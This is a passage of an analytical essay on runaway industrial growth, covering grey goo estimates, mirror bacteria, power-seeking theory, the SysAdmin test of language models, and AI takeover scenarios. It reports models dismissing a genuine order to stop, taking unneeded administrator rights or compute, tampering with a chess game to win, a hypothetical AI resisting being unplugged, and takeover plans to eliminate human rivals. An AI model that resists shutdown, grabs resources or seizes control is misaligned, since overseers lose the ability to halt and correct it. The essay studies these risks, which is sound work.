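where M₀ is the mass of the first replicator, 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and τ is the copying time. Growth ends when the replicators contain all the carbon in the biosphere, at about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. Solving for t gives

t = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds

or just over two hours. The formula assumes that each new part starts work as soon as it is ready. If every machine had to be complete before it began copying, the process would need 109 doublings and take about three hours. For comparison, the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to divide, and they can digest only a few kinds of food.

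If the machines drifted on the wind from one place at 10 metres a second, they would take about a month to reach the whole world. From 10,000 evenly spaced sites they would take about six hours, and from a million sites about 40 minutes. Distance therefore offers much more protection against an accident in one laboratory than against an attacker who scatters the machines from aircraft.

Scarce elements could also cause delays. Existing designs contain 19 to 41 times as much sulphur as living matter does, so a replicator might have to process 41 times as much living matter as it needs for its other elements. A two-hour process would then take three to four days. Better designs could probably avoid most such shortages.

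The replicators might run out of energy before they finished, because diamond-like material holds more energy than the living matter it would replace. Even then, the plants and animals would be dead, and the leftover carbon could escape as carbon dioxide.

### How heat turns hours into months

Building things atom by atom releases heat. Freitas assumes 100 megajoules per kilogram of product, Drexler's estimate for designs not specially made to save energy. Released over two hours, that heat would burn or boil the machines' food supply. The machines could multiply freely only until they gave off heat as fast as the planet could radiate it at a tolerable temperature. After that, their total heat output would have to stay constant, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before.

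To find the length of the last doubling, Freitas divides the heat it releases by the extra heat that the Earth would radiate at a higher temperature. A planet 4 °C warmer would radiate about 9,700 terawatts more in his calculation, nearly 500 times present world energy use. He puts the heat of the last doubling at about 5 × 10²³ joules:

5 × 10²³ ÷ 9.7 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5 × 10⁷ seconds

That is about 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20. The table converts his results for other temperatures and building methods into ordinary units.

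| Warming | 100 megajoules per kg | 10 megajoules per kg | 0.1 megajoules per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 19 months | 8 weeks | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 92 °C (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Faster replicators would be easier to detect because they would heat the planet more. Freitas chose 4 °C as roughly the smallest change that climate scientists would notice at once. That now looks far too high, since they have already measured 1.37 °C of warming without difficulty. Replicators slow enough to avoid noticeable heating would still have to outpace plant regrowth, which Freitas estimates would require removing between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's living matter each year.

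Freitas's figure of 20 months is less reliable than the argument behind it. By his own rule, the slowed doublings together take twice as long as the last one, so the total would be more than three years. But he also overestimates the heat, assuming 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, although less than a quarter of that matter becomes nanorobots and the last doubling produces only half of them. His total is five times the heat that burning the whole biosphere would release. Correcting both errors gives about ten weeks for the last doubling and just under five months for the whole heat-limited period.

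### Is detection enough?

Within weeks of the paper's publication, the programmer Hal Finney objected to it in a mailing-list post, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He called the 20-month case absurd because people would notice a missing city long before they noticed the change in temperature. He also thought 100 megajoules per kilogram was too high. Plants need only 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, and Drexler considered 0.1 possible in theory. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, Freitas's seven-month scenario, in which the Earth warms by 19 °C, would take about three weeks.

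Finney mainly objected that Freitas treated detection as hard and defence as easy. One of Freitas's proposed defences would use about 10²¹ nanorobots to inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year. Finney pointed out that this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the attacking replicators in the same paper were less efficient than a plant.

Robert Bradbury, who had reviewed drafts of the paper, replied the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He agreed that people would probably notice sooner and said the aim had been to set outer limits. He expected early nanotechnology to be less efficient than biology, which has had billions of years to improve, and knew of no evidence that a machine could save energy and still copy itself quickly. He added that monitoring could begin with existing heat sensors, and that destroying a complicated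 machine takes much less energy than building one. He thought the difference between 7 and 20 months hardly mattered, because a prepared world could respond in weeks and an unprepared one would lose either way.

Bradbury has the better argument about early machines, but he concedes much of Finney's case in his last point. Heat gives people time, but this helps only if they already have a weapon that works across the whole planet without doing comparable damage, and nobody has built one.

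Two other scenarios in the paper are harder to defend against. In the first, machines about half a thousandth of a millimetre across float in the air and use sunlight to build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide. Freitas calculates that if they started out evenly spread, they would go from 1 per cent of their maximum shading to the full amount in about three and a half hours. His proposed defenders, which would trail fine nets through the air, need about a day for one sweep. Dust monitors that could detect a hundred-millionth of the final population would extend the warning to about 14 hours. The machines' growth would slow once they shaded one another, so the defenders could catch up, but only after the sky had gone dark. Freitas thinks such machines would be very difficult to build, because they could use almost nothing but carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen.

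In the second scenario, an attacker wants to destroy living things rather than turn them into machines. The machines would multiply quietly and then all attack at once. Freitas calculates that about 40 grams of them could kill a person in one second. The heat limit on converting the biosphere offers much less protection here, because killing requires far less material. Freitas considers machines able to consume the biosphere highly unlikely to arise by accident, so the serious grey goo threat is a deliberately built weapon. He recommended an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and copy themselves. He also recommended research on defences and satellite monitoring for unexplained heat.

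### Manufacturing without free-living machines

Drexler later said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo". In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that making things with molecular precision doesn't require free-living replicators. A desktop factory could hold specialised machines in fixed positions and pass parts between them on conveyor belts. Such factories could still multiply by making parts for more factories. They would not need to find food, digest it or survive outdoors, and adding those abilities would complicate them without improving their products.

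Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler compared this to a blacksmith's tools. A blacksmith can use them to make another set, but they do nothing on their own. A manufacturing system that lacks something it needs to copy itself is safe in the same way. Lunar engineers had regarded the last few per cent of closure as an obstacle, but here the gap is deliberate. It does little to limit production, because a system that makes 90 per cent of itself still turns each tonne of supplied parts into ten tonnes of product.

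Freitas and Merkle helped to draft guidelines for such systems, which the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, completed in 2000. The main technical safeguards are:

- **Broadcast control:** the machine carries no complete program and copies itself only while people send it instructions.
- **Artificial "vitamins":** it needs a fuel or component that does not exist in nature.
- **Expiry:** a clock or counter switches off copying. Limiting the number of generations is not enough if each machine can make unlimited copies, so designers have to limit both.
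- **Encrypted blueprints:** any copying error scrambles the whole design, so a faulty machine cannot pass on a slightly different version. This should prevent evolution.

These rules would make an accidental escape very unlikely, but they would not stop someone from deliberately building a free-living replicator without the safeguards. In 2004, Drexler still considered runaway replicators physically possible, though far beyond the technology of the time, and he was much more concerned about arms control than about an accident.

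### Could anyone build an assembler?

Some chemists doubted that Drexler's assemblers could work at all. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, set out two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. To control a reaction, a machine would have to guide many neighbouring atoms at once, but its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so they would not all fit in the space. The atoms it was moving would also stick to the fingers and not come off.

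Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, bring reactive molecules together in the right positions without holding every atom. Smalley answered that they do this in water, using a chemistry that cannot make steel or silicon chips. Drexler's machines would operate without water, so enzymes show that molecular assembly is possible, but not that it would work in those conditions.

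A National Research Council committee, asked by the US Congress to assess such manufacturing, concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict its speed, accuracy or efficiency. The copying time of 100 seconds and the energy requirement of 100 megajoules per kilogram are therefore assumptions about machines that may never exist.

Laboratory machines remain far simpler. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester made a molecular machine that joined amino acids in a fixed order, but the chemists had to load the amino acids onto its track beforehand, and each step took hours. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that can get its materials and energy from a forest.

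### Mirror bacteria

Smalley's objections do not apply to bacteria, which already copy themselves using materials from their surroundings. A bacterium that nothing could eat, infect or fight off might be as dangerous as many of the machines Drexler imagined.

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each such molecule. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and all the molecules would have to reverse at once. Scientists might eventually make one in a laboratory.

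In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against trying. Some of them had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that there was a serious risk. The argument of Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, has four main steps:

1. Mirror bacteria could find food. *Escherichia coli* and many other species can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and so could their mirror versions. Engineers could also enable them to eat ordinary sugar.
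2. Their natural enemies might not harm them. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators and natural antibiotics might have little effect.
3. Immune systems might not recognise them. Bacteria regularly leak through the skin, gut and lungs, and the body normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might keep multiplying instead.
4. They could therefore spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

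The evidence is strongest for the first two steps. For the third, experiments show that mirror proteins resist the cutting that immune cells use to identify invaders, and do not reliably trigger antibodies. But these experiments tested isolated molecules, and a whole bacterium might provoke other defences. The fourth step is the most speculative. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that scientists would have to make mirror bacteria to confirm whether they would outcompete ordinary ones. Adamala and colleagues say only that they cannot rule out the worst case.

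Detecting heat, as in Freitas's argument, would offer little protection against mirror bacteria. They would not have to turn the biosphere into copies of themselves to cause harm, since an infection can kill an animal while the bacteria still make up a small part of its body. They would also grow at ordinary speeds, so they would add no unusual heat for a satellite to detect.

Mirror bacteria could be made to depend on a molecule that does not exist in nature, as biologists can already do with ordinary bacteria, but Adamala and colleagues expect that evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard. Someone could also remove it on purpose, which would be much easier than creating the first mirror bacterium. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops would not solve the problem either, because people could not deploy them across every forest and ocean.

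#### How close is it?

Creating mirror bacteria would not require superintelligence or a molecular assembler. One route combines two existing lines of research. Chemists can already make long mirror-image strands of DNA and large mirror proteins, and biologists are learning to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. Once they can build a complete bacterium this way, they could in principle repeat the process with mirror parts. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million in grants to design and build mirror cells.

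In 2026 Katarzyna Adamala's laboratory at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, a synthetic cell made of molecules of ordinary handedness that grows, copies its DNA and divides. Its genome has 90,000 base pairs, fewer than the 113,000 that biologists had thought a living cell might need, according to the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle*. The cells can already compete, since a faster-growing variant displaced the original within five generations.

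SpudCell is still far from independent. The Next Web (2026) reports that it contains 36 purified enzymes and grows by merging with "feeder" bubbles full of nutrients. After five generations something in it breaks down, according to Scientific American. It falls short of closure, like a factory that still imports its most complicated machinery. The 2024 warning put mirror life at least a decade away, and two of its signatories, writing for Think Global Health, gave a range of 10 to 30 years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI could bring mirror bacteria considerably closer, according to The Straits Times.

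Institutions have responded unusually early. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. In July the US government barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a policy published by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR, 2026). The scientists who gave the warning want research on useful mirror molecules to continue, since some could become long-lasting medicines. But they disagree with others, and sometimes among themselves, about where research should stop.

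*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that waiting for warning signs would be a mistake, because the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. It recommends that the United States work openly with China and other scientific powers, and promise not to create mirror life even if it suspects that a rival is trying. There is still no binding worldwide ban, and the American policy does not prohibit privately funded work, as noted by the CITI Program, which trains scientists in research rules.

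## Why would anyone keep growing until resources ran out?

Bacteria multiply without needing a reason, as runaway nanorobots would, but factories multiply only if somebody keeps deciding to build more. Step 4 of the exhaustion argument assumes that these decisions continue until supplies run out. That might happen if an AI system had goals that always required more resources, or if rival firms and states were each afraid to stop first.

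### The argument from an AI's goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI system with harmless-sounding goals could still do harm. The example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, because it can't play chess while it is off. It would also steal resources and break into other computers to copy itself.

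Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. A highly capable AI system chooses the actions that best serve its final goal.
2. For almost any final goal, more matter, energy, space and time would help.
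3. The goal does not include the welfare of the people who would lose those resources.
4. Taking more resources costs the system less than it gains.

The system therefore keeps taking resources, including those on which people depend. Whether it would also kill people is a separate question.

Bostrom defends the fourth premise by pointing to future technology. A sufficiently advanced system could turn almost any matter into something useful, such as computers, backups or defences. A single successful launch of a self-copying space probe might gradually bring in the resources of other stars. Even a system whose goals concerned only its home planet could use those resources to guard it. But Bostrom accepts that the premise can fail when a system has no easy way to acquire resources, or when equally powerful rivals already hold them.

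Omohundro also qualifies the argument by defining drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He is describing what happens if designers do nothing to prevent them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why the drawbacks of acquiring resources matter. If a system gains new options without any drawbacks and keeps all its old ones, its best available result cannot get worse. But acquiring resources takes time, changes the surroundings and may provoke a response. For example, a paperclip-making AI that seized a steelworks while people still ran its power station might soon lose its electricity.

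### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They model the world as a finite set of states, and an agent's actions move it from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a score. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible total. The power of a state s measures how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

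Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

V(s) is the highest total reward available from s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and γ is how much each step's reward counts relative to the previous step's. The first factor converts the total into a reward per step.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two permanent states takes the better one, which raises its power to 2/3. With n such states to choose from, its power is n/(n + 1).

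The main theorems work by counting. If turning left leads to one permanent state and turning right leads to three, the best of the four is on the right three times out of four. More generally, suppose the outcomes on one side include a relabelled copy of all the outcomes on the other. For every reward function that favours the smaller side, swapping the rewards between matching states produces one that favours the larger side. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

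Turner and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. Their theorems apply only to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal.

More power is not always worth seeking, either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a later work by Turner, gives an example in which an agent can move to a state with a power of 3/4 or to one with a power of 2/3, and moving to the lower-power state is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers some formal support for the resource claim, assuming that money, energy and computing make an agent better at pursuing any goal it might have.

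An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with depletion more directly. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, explains that the model's agent divides the universe into regions and adds up the value of what happens in each. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it strips out the region's resources whenever it can use them to gain more elsewhere. If the agent could lose at most c by ruining a region, it ruins the region whenever it would gain more than c elsewhere.

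### What the critics say

Thorstad replies that nobody should be surprised if an AI that cares nothing for people treats them badly. In the model, designers could give a large weight to the region where people live. He adds that an agent can find something useful without pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. The exhaustion argument requires that AI systems would pursue resources to the point of catastrophe, and none of the theorems shows this.

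Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions, because designers do not choose them at random. He imagines adding a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. He calls this network Dreamland. By the same counting argument, an agent would go there under most reward functions. If a capable agent would see that these states are all much the same, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. If it wouldn't, engineers could easily keep it from causing harm by adding a Dreamland.

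The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study an AI with randomly chosen desires. He found that it would tend to favour choices that left less to chance, preserved its desires or gave it more choices later, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. One reader objected that his models contain no action resembling resource acquisition, so they could not have revealed such a tendency. Gallow thinks critics should focus on how he assigned probabilities to different desires, and has asked them how they would assign them instead.

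Random desires are a poor guide for either side, because developers train AI systems on human writing and on tasks that people want done. That makes a paperclip maximiser less likely than it would be if an AI's desires were chosen at random. Thorstad points out that designers would want to give people a large weight, but this does not show that they know how. The theorems give researchers a good reason to test AI systems for resource-seeking, but they don't establish how likely such behaviour is.

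### Goals that can be satisfied

An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible always has a reason to make another. Bostrom points out that even an AI told to make 32 paperclips might keep using extra resources to recheck its count, if doing so had no downside for it.

A small penalty for each check would make the AI stop checking. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that it has made 32 good paperclips, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. Without a penalty, the AI never has a reason to stop, because every check helps a little. If the penalty for each check equals a 0.01-point fall in its chance of success, the AI stops after two.

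Limiting what an AI can achieve is therefore not enough. Its goal must also penalize the resources it uses, or the harm it does by taking them. One of Thorstad's suggestions is to cap the total value an AI can assign to any outcome, which would make it less willing to sacrifice one region for huge gains elsewhere. Even with a cap, it might keep collecting resources for tiny improvements if there were no such penalty.

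The same distinction applies to people. A household that needs a refrigerator can buy one and stop, but two states that each want the larger army can't both be satisfied.

### Do current models take more than they need?

AI systems can learn to control useful objects without being directly rewarded for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated world. They scored points only for hiding or finding, but the hiders learned to grab blocks, build barriers and lock them in place.

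In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested seven language models in a more realistic setting. They put the models in charge of a Linux computer inside a sealed test environment and gave them routine jobs, such as creating a user account. A model could do only the job, or it could also take something it didn't need, such as permanent administrator rights or computing power from other programs.

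Each model worked through ten tasks in a row, ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks. The prompt contained either a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests, a warning that people would look for shortcuts, both, or neither.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the seven models tested, also judged all the logs, including its own, and flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks, or 1.8 per cent. Human reviewers agreed in 40 of those cases. The table gives each model's average over the four conditions.

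| Model | All power-seeking, corrected after human review | Resource acquisition, before correction | Resisted an order to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 0.3% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.3% | 3.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 30% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Resource acquisition averaged 0.87 per cent. The judge flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers told a model to seek power, so the test could detect obvious cases. But the small differences between models mean little. GPT-5 mini scored higher for resource acquisition than for power-seeking as a whole, which could not happen if the scores counted the same behaviour consistently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score came partly from starting later tasks without instructions, which Azarm and colleagues regard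 more as confusion than strategy.

Models were more likely to overreach when a task was hard. The judge flagged 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer. A threat of termination did not increase power-seeking. The rate was 1 per cent with the threat alone, half the rate without any threat or warning.

The refusals to stop may matter more for step 4, since people can't halt an expanding industry if its machines ignore them. In the test, the model received a genuine security alert, with the correct code, instructing it to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 often dismissed the alert as a trick because it arrived as an ordinary user message, and GPT-5.2 asked for signed credentials. Both responses were mistaken here, although some suspicion of unexpected orders is sensible.

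Azarm and colleagues also mention a 2025 experiment in which language models had to beat a chess engine. Some cheated by tampering with the game when they were losing. Like Omohundro's chess robot, these models disregarded limits, but they did not try to acquire more resources.

These results are good evidence that the tested models rarely grab resources during short, routine jobs, but much weaker evidence of how a system would behave if it managed factories for years. Each task lasted at most 25 turns, which left little time for extra resources to become useful, and stronger models have appeared since. The human reviewers also checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had cleared, so they could have missed some cases.

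### Competition between owners

Competition could drive growth even if no AI system ever wanted anything for itself. Binder gives the example of two countries with equal output, in which full reinvestment would produce growth at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year. One country reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, so it grows at 0.4. After two years, their outputs are

e^(0.8 × 2) ≈ 5.0 and e^(0.4 × 2) ≈ 2.2

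times the starting level. The first country now produces more than twice as much as the second. After five years it produces more than seven times as much.

The second country may feel forced to reinvest more, even if its people would prefer better houses. If it catches up, neither country has gained an advantage, but both are using resources faster. Binder expects this pressure to affect firms as well as states, and notes that a fully automated economy could outproduce its rivals in every kind of weapon. But a state with enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack doesn't need to match every rival's steel output.

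Hanson, whose growth model appears earlier, described a more extreme race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, a 1998 paper about settling other star systems. In it, colonists compete for resources that nobody owns yet. Those who put a lot of their resources into traveling fast and sending out more ships arrive first, so their descendants come to dominate the frontier. The race uses up shared resources, even if most of the original colonists would have preferred to live more comfortably and travel more slowly.

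The argument is strongest where nobody owns the resource. States and firms already own most farmland and ore, but nobody owns Earth's capacity to radiate heat. If a fusion company builds another power station, it receives all the revenue, while the whole world shares the warming. Its rivals have the same incentive, so together they could overheat the planet even though none of them wanted to.

#### Why efficiency might not help

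In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient machines could increase the use of resources, which is now called the rebound effect. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for each ton of iron by more than two-thirds, but their total coal use had risen tenfold in about 30 years because they made so much more iron.

The result depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. Suppose a new process halves both the energy needed to make a product and its price. If people buy 40 per cent more, total energy use falls by 30 per cent. If they buy three times as much, it rises by half. Most people don't heat their homes three times as much when heating becomes cheap, so the rebound in heating is usually partial.

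An economy that reinvests everything would use efficiency gains to grow faster. If a new factory design needs half as much steel as the old one, the owners can build two factories with the steel that one used to take, so they save no steel. Efficiency would reduce resource use only if the owners had a reason to stop expanding.

### Who would want so much?

A reader of Binder's work asked who would buy a car every other day. Factories exist because somebody eventually wants what they make, so growth should slow when people have enough.

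Investors could keep growth going for a while by buying machines that make more machines. But if they invest for profit, they must expect someone to buy the final products. Binder's tenfold increase in output, which would give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American, would take 3.3 doublings. A fusion economy would reach the heat limit after about seven doublings, and a solar economy would run out of land after about eight. Providing that living standard would therefore take less than half the doublings needed to reach either limit.

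People might want more than that. Binder mentions custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care, and some owners might want to run ever larger numbers of AI systems. But each further doubling requires as much new demand as all the growth before it, so comforts alone could sustain the growth only if they became extraordinarily wasteful.

Other readers replied that growth need not depend on consumers. Rival states could absorb any amount of output in an arms race, and a government or movement could use it to remake the world according to its ideology. AI systems that owned the factories could also expand for their own purposes, much as players of factory-building games expand across a planet without selling anything to its native animals. The original questioner answered that these were special scenarios, not the normal result of economic growth.

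That answer is fair, but it doesn't make the scenarios unlikely. At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent about 40 per cent of its output on the military. By 1948 the share had fallen below 5 per cent. A rivalry can absorb far more output than consumers would, but it can also end long before resources run out. To reach the Earth's limits, an arms race would have to continue through several doublings after there was enough output to make everyone rich.

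### What could stop growth first?

#### Prices and property

Rising prices would slow the use of anything that people buy and sell. Expensive copper encourages manufacturers to use aluminium, and expensive land makes new solar farms less profitable. These changes can conserve a resource while leaving some people unable to afford it.

Property rights also give owners a reason to save. The owner of a copper mine may leave ore in the ground if its value will grow faster than the money from selling it now and investing the proceeds. At today's interest rates, waiting might pay if the price of copper rose by 5 per cent a year. In an economy that grew at a continuous rate of 0.6 a year and paid investors a similar return, the price would have to rise by more than 80 per cent a year. Very fast growth therefore weakens the incentive to conserve when conservation matters most.

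Waste heat has no market price. Governments could tax it or sell a limited number of permits, as some already do for carbon dioxide. A tax in one country would help little if power stations moved to another, so a heat limit would probably require an international agreement.

#### Treaties and verification

Binder doubts that governments could stop an industrial explosion altogether. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States banned them and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industry. Even if both countries agreed to a ban, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology, and a country that broke the ban could become vastly richer within a few years.

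A treaty that limited the total size of industry would restrict its members less than a ban on automation, because every country could become rich before the limit applied. Rivals might still fear that someone would cheat, but cheating on the necessary scale would be hard to hide. The solar farms alone would cover areas the size of countries, and satellites can detect solar farms and large sources of heat. Secret software or a small biological laboratory would be much harder to find.

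Inspectors would also have some time to detect cheating. If a cheating country started with 1 per cent of its rivals' industrial capacity and doubled it every year while they stood still, it would need almost seven years to catch up. A country that started with half their capacity would need only one year. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the largest powers most closely, and those are the hardest to punish.

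Existing agreements offer limited guidance. Countries have kept a ban on mining in Antarctica since 1998, but mining there would be expensive anyway. The Montreal Protocol greatly reduced the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, helped by affordable substitutes. A limit on industrial growth would require states to give up something much more valuable. They might still choose limits for their own reasons.

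### If AI systems do as they are told

An obedient AI would not pursue resources for a goal of its own, but careless instructions would still be a danger. If told to maximise a company's output, with no limit on harm to others, it might behave much like the paperclip maker until somebody told it to stop.

Better control of AI would not by itself remove the competitive reasons for growth. A government could still order perfectly obedient machines to expand because it feared a rival, and a power company could still add heat to the atmosphere because it bore only a tiny share of the damage. But better control would leave the decision with people, who need food and a tolerable climate and could use the same machines to monitor an agreement to limit growth.

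## Which other catastrophes might come first?

An automated economy would take roughly 7 to 17 years to reach the limits on heat or land. A catastrophe that requires less growth, or none, could happen before then.

Step 5 covers both death and poverty, which need different evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse, in which survivors can never rebuild, and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have no real say over the future. People live in many places and in different conditions, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain both a terrible disaster and why nobody would survive it and recover.

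### Takeover before industry grows

The best-known rival hypothesis is that AI would remove the threat people pose to it while industry was still close to its present size. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* gives a shorter version of the argument.

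The argument starts from the premise that developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and cannot reliably choose or inspect the goals that result. A system with the wrong goals would seek resources and control, since these help with almost any goal. People could switch it off or build a second system with different goals. MIRI expects the system to eliminate such rivals for good if it had an easy way to do it. *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that it would act before people could create other AIs.

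The AI might not have to be superintelligent. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that systems no more capable than people could still outnumber them. He calculates that the computers used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

An AI might gain control years before it could survive without people, because it might need little new industry to take control but would need a lot to replace human workers. If it killed people too soon, it would lose its electricity and spare parts. It would have to either keep people working or wait until machines could maintain the whole supply network.

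The evidence for this hypothesis is mostly theoretical. In the SysAdmin tests, some models ignored a genuine order to stop but rarely took resources they didn't need. According to a Lawfare review, the book leaves open how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

MIRI supports its answer to the second question with a comparison to chess, in which no person can beat the best programs. But both sides in chess start with equal forces, whereas an AI would start without an army or a secure power supply, and even a brilliant player can lose from a bad enough position. This objection weakens as people give AI control of more weapons and infrastructure.

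### Death as a side effect of industry

An AI that did not regard people as a threat might still kill them by building too much. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs used the world's resources for their own ends and didn't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect". This hypothesis is the closest to the exhaustion argument because industrial growth would cause the deaths, but people would already have lost the power to stop that growth.

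MIRI writes that self-replicating machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months through its waste and heat. If energy use had to double seven times from today's level in four months, it would double every 17 days. If the AI began with a thousandth of the world's industry, it would need ten more doublings in the same period, for a total of 17, or one a week.

Even with free energy, Binder's leaner version of the whole economy takes five to six months to double. A catastrophe within months therefore requires industrial methods far faster than any that engineers have worked out. MIRI assumes AI would invent such methods. It describes a superintelligence as at least the equal of a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, and expects it to favour very small machines because they can build and test things more quickly. With methods closer to today's,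 the danger would take years to develop.

People would probably notice if the oceans were about to boil, and *John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that they would fight back. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it would exterminate them on purpose. In both cases, few people would die merely as a side effect of construction. This argument is persuasive if people still have weapons and functioning governments, but much less so if the AI already controls both.

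### What would it cost to spare people?

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 0.8 terawatts. The table compares this with the power a machine economy might have available. It also shows the power needed to make everyone's food with electricity, assuming nine-tenths of that electricity is wasted, and to supply all the energy people use now.

| Energy available | Human bodies: 0.8 terawatts | Food from electricity: 8 terawatts | Present energy use: 20 terawatts |
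|---|---|---|---|
| 100 terawatts | 0.8% | 8% | 20% |
| 1,000 terawatts | 0.08% | 0.8% | 2% |
| 6,000 terawatts (panels on all land) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| The Sun's whole output | 2 parts in 10¹⁵ | 2 parts in 10¹⁴ | 5 parts in 10¹⁴ |

People need very little matter too. Everything they have built weighs roughly 1.1 trillion tonnes, about one five-billionth of the Earth's mass.

Besides food and power, people need a tolerable climate. An AI that wanted them to be able to live outdoors would have to stop adding heat to the planet after six or seven doublings, or move its industry elsewhere. Sparing people could therefore mean giving up most of its potential growth if it planned to stay on Earth, but an AI that planned to use the Sun's whole output would give up less than half a billionth of it by leaving the Earth its normal sunlight.

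In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt assumes the AI will eventually expand far into space. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Even preserving the Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the AI could ultimately reach. Keeping people alive in shelters would take even less, although they might lose the rest of the living world.

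Even if an AI would lose little by sparing the Earth, it would still need a reason to do so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky rightly argues that the size of the solar system alone wouldn't protect us. He is answering people who think it is so large that an indifferent AI would leave the Earth alone. He compares Earth's share of sunlight to $77 of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that is no reason to expect him to.

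Greenblatt's argument requires a small motive as well. He puts the chance that an AI in control would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive at 85 per cent. It might have picked up some concern for people in training, or expect other beings, such as aliens, to reward it for sparing them. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not be enough:

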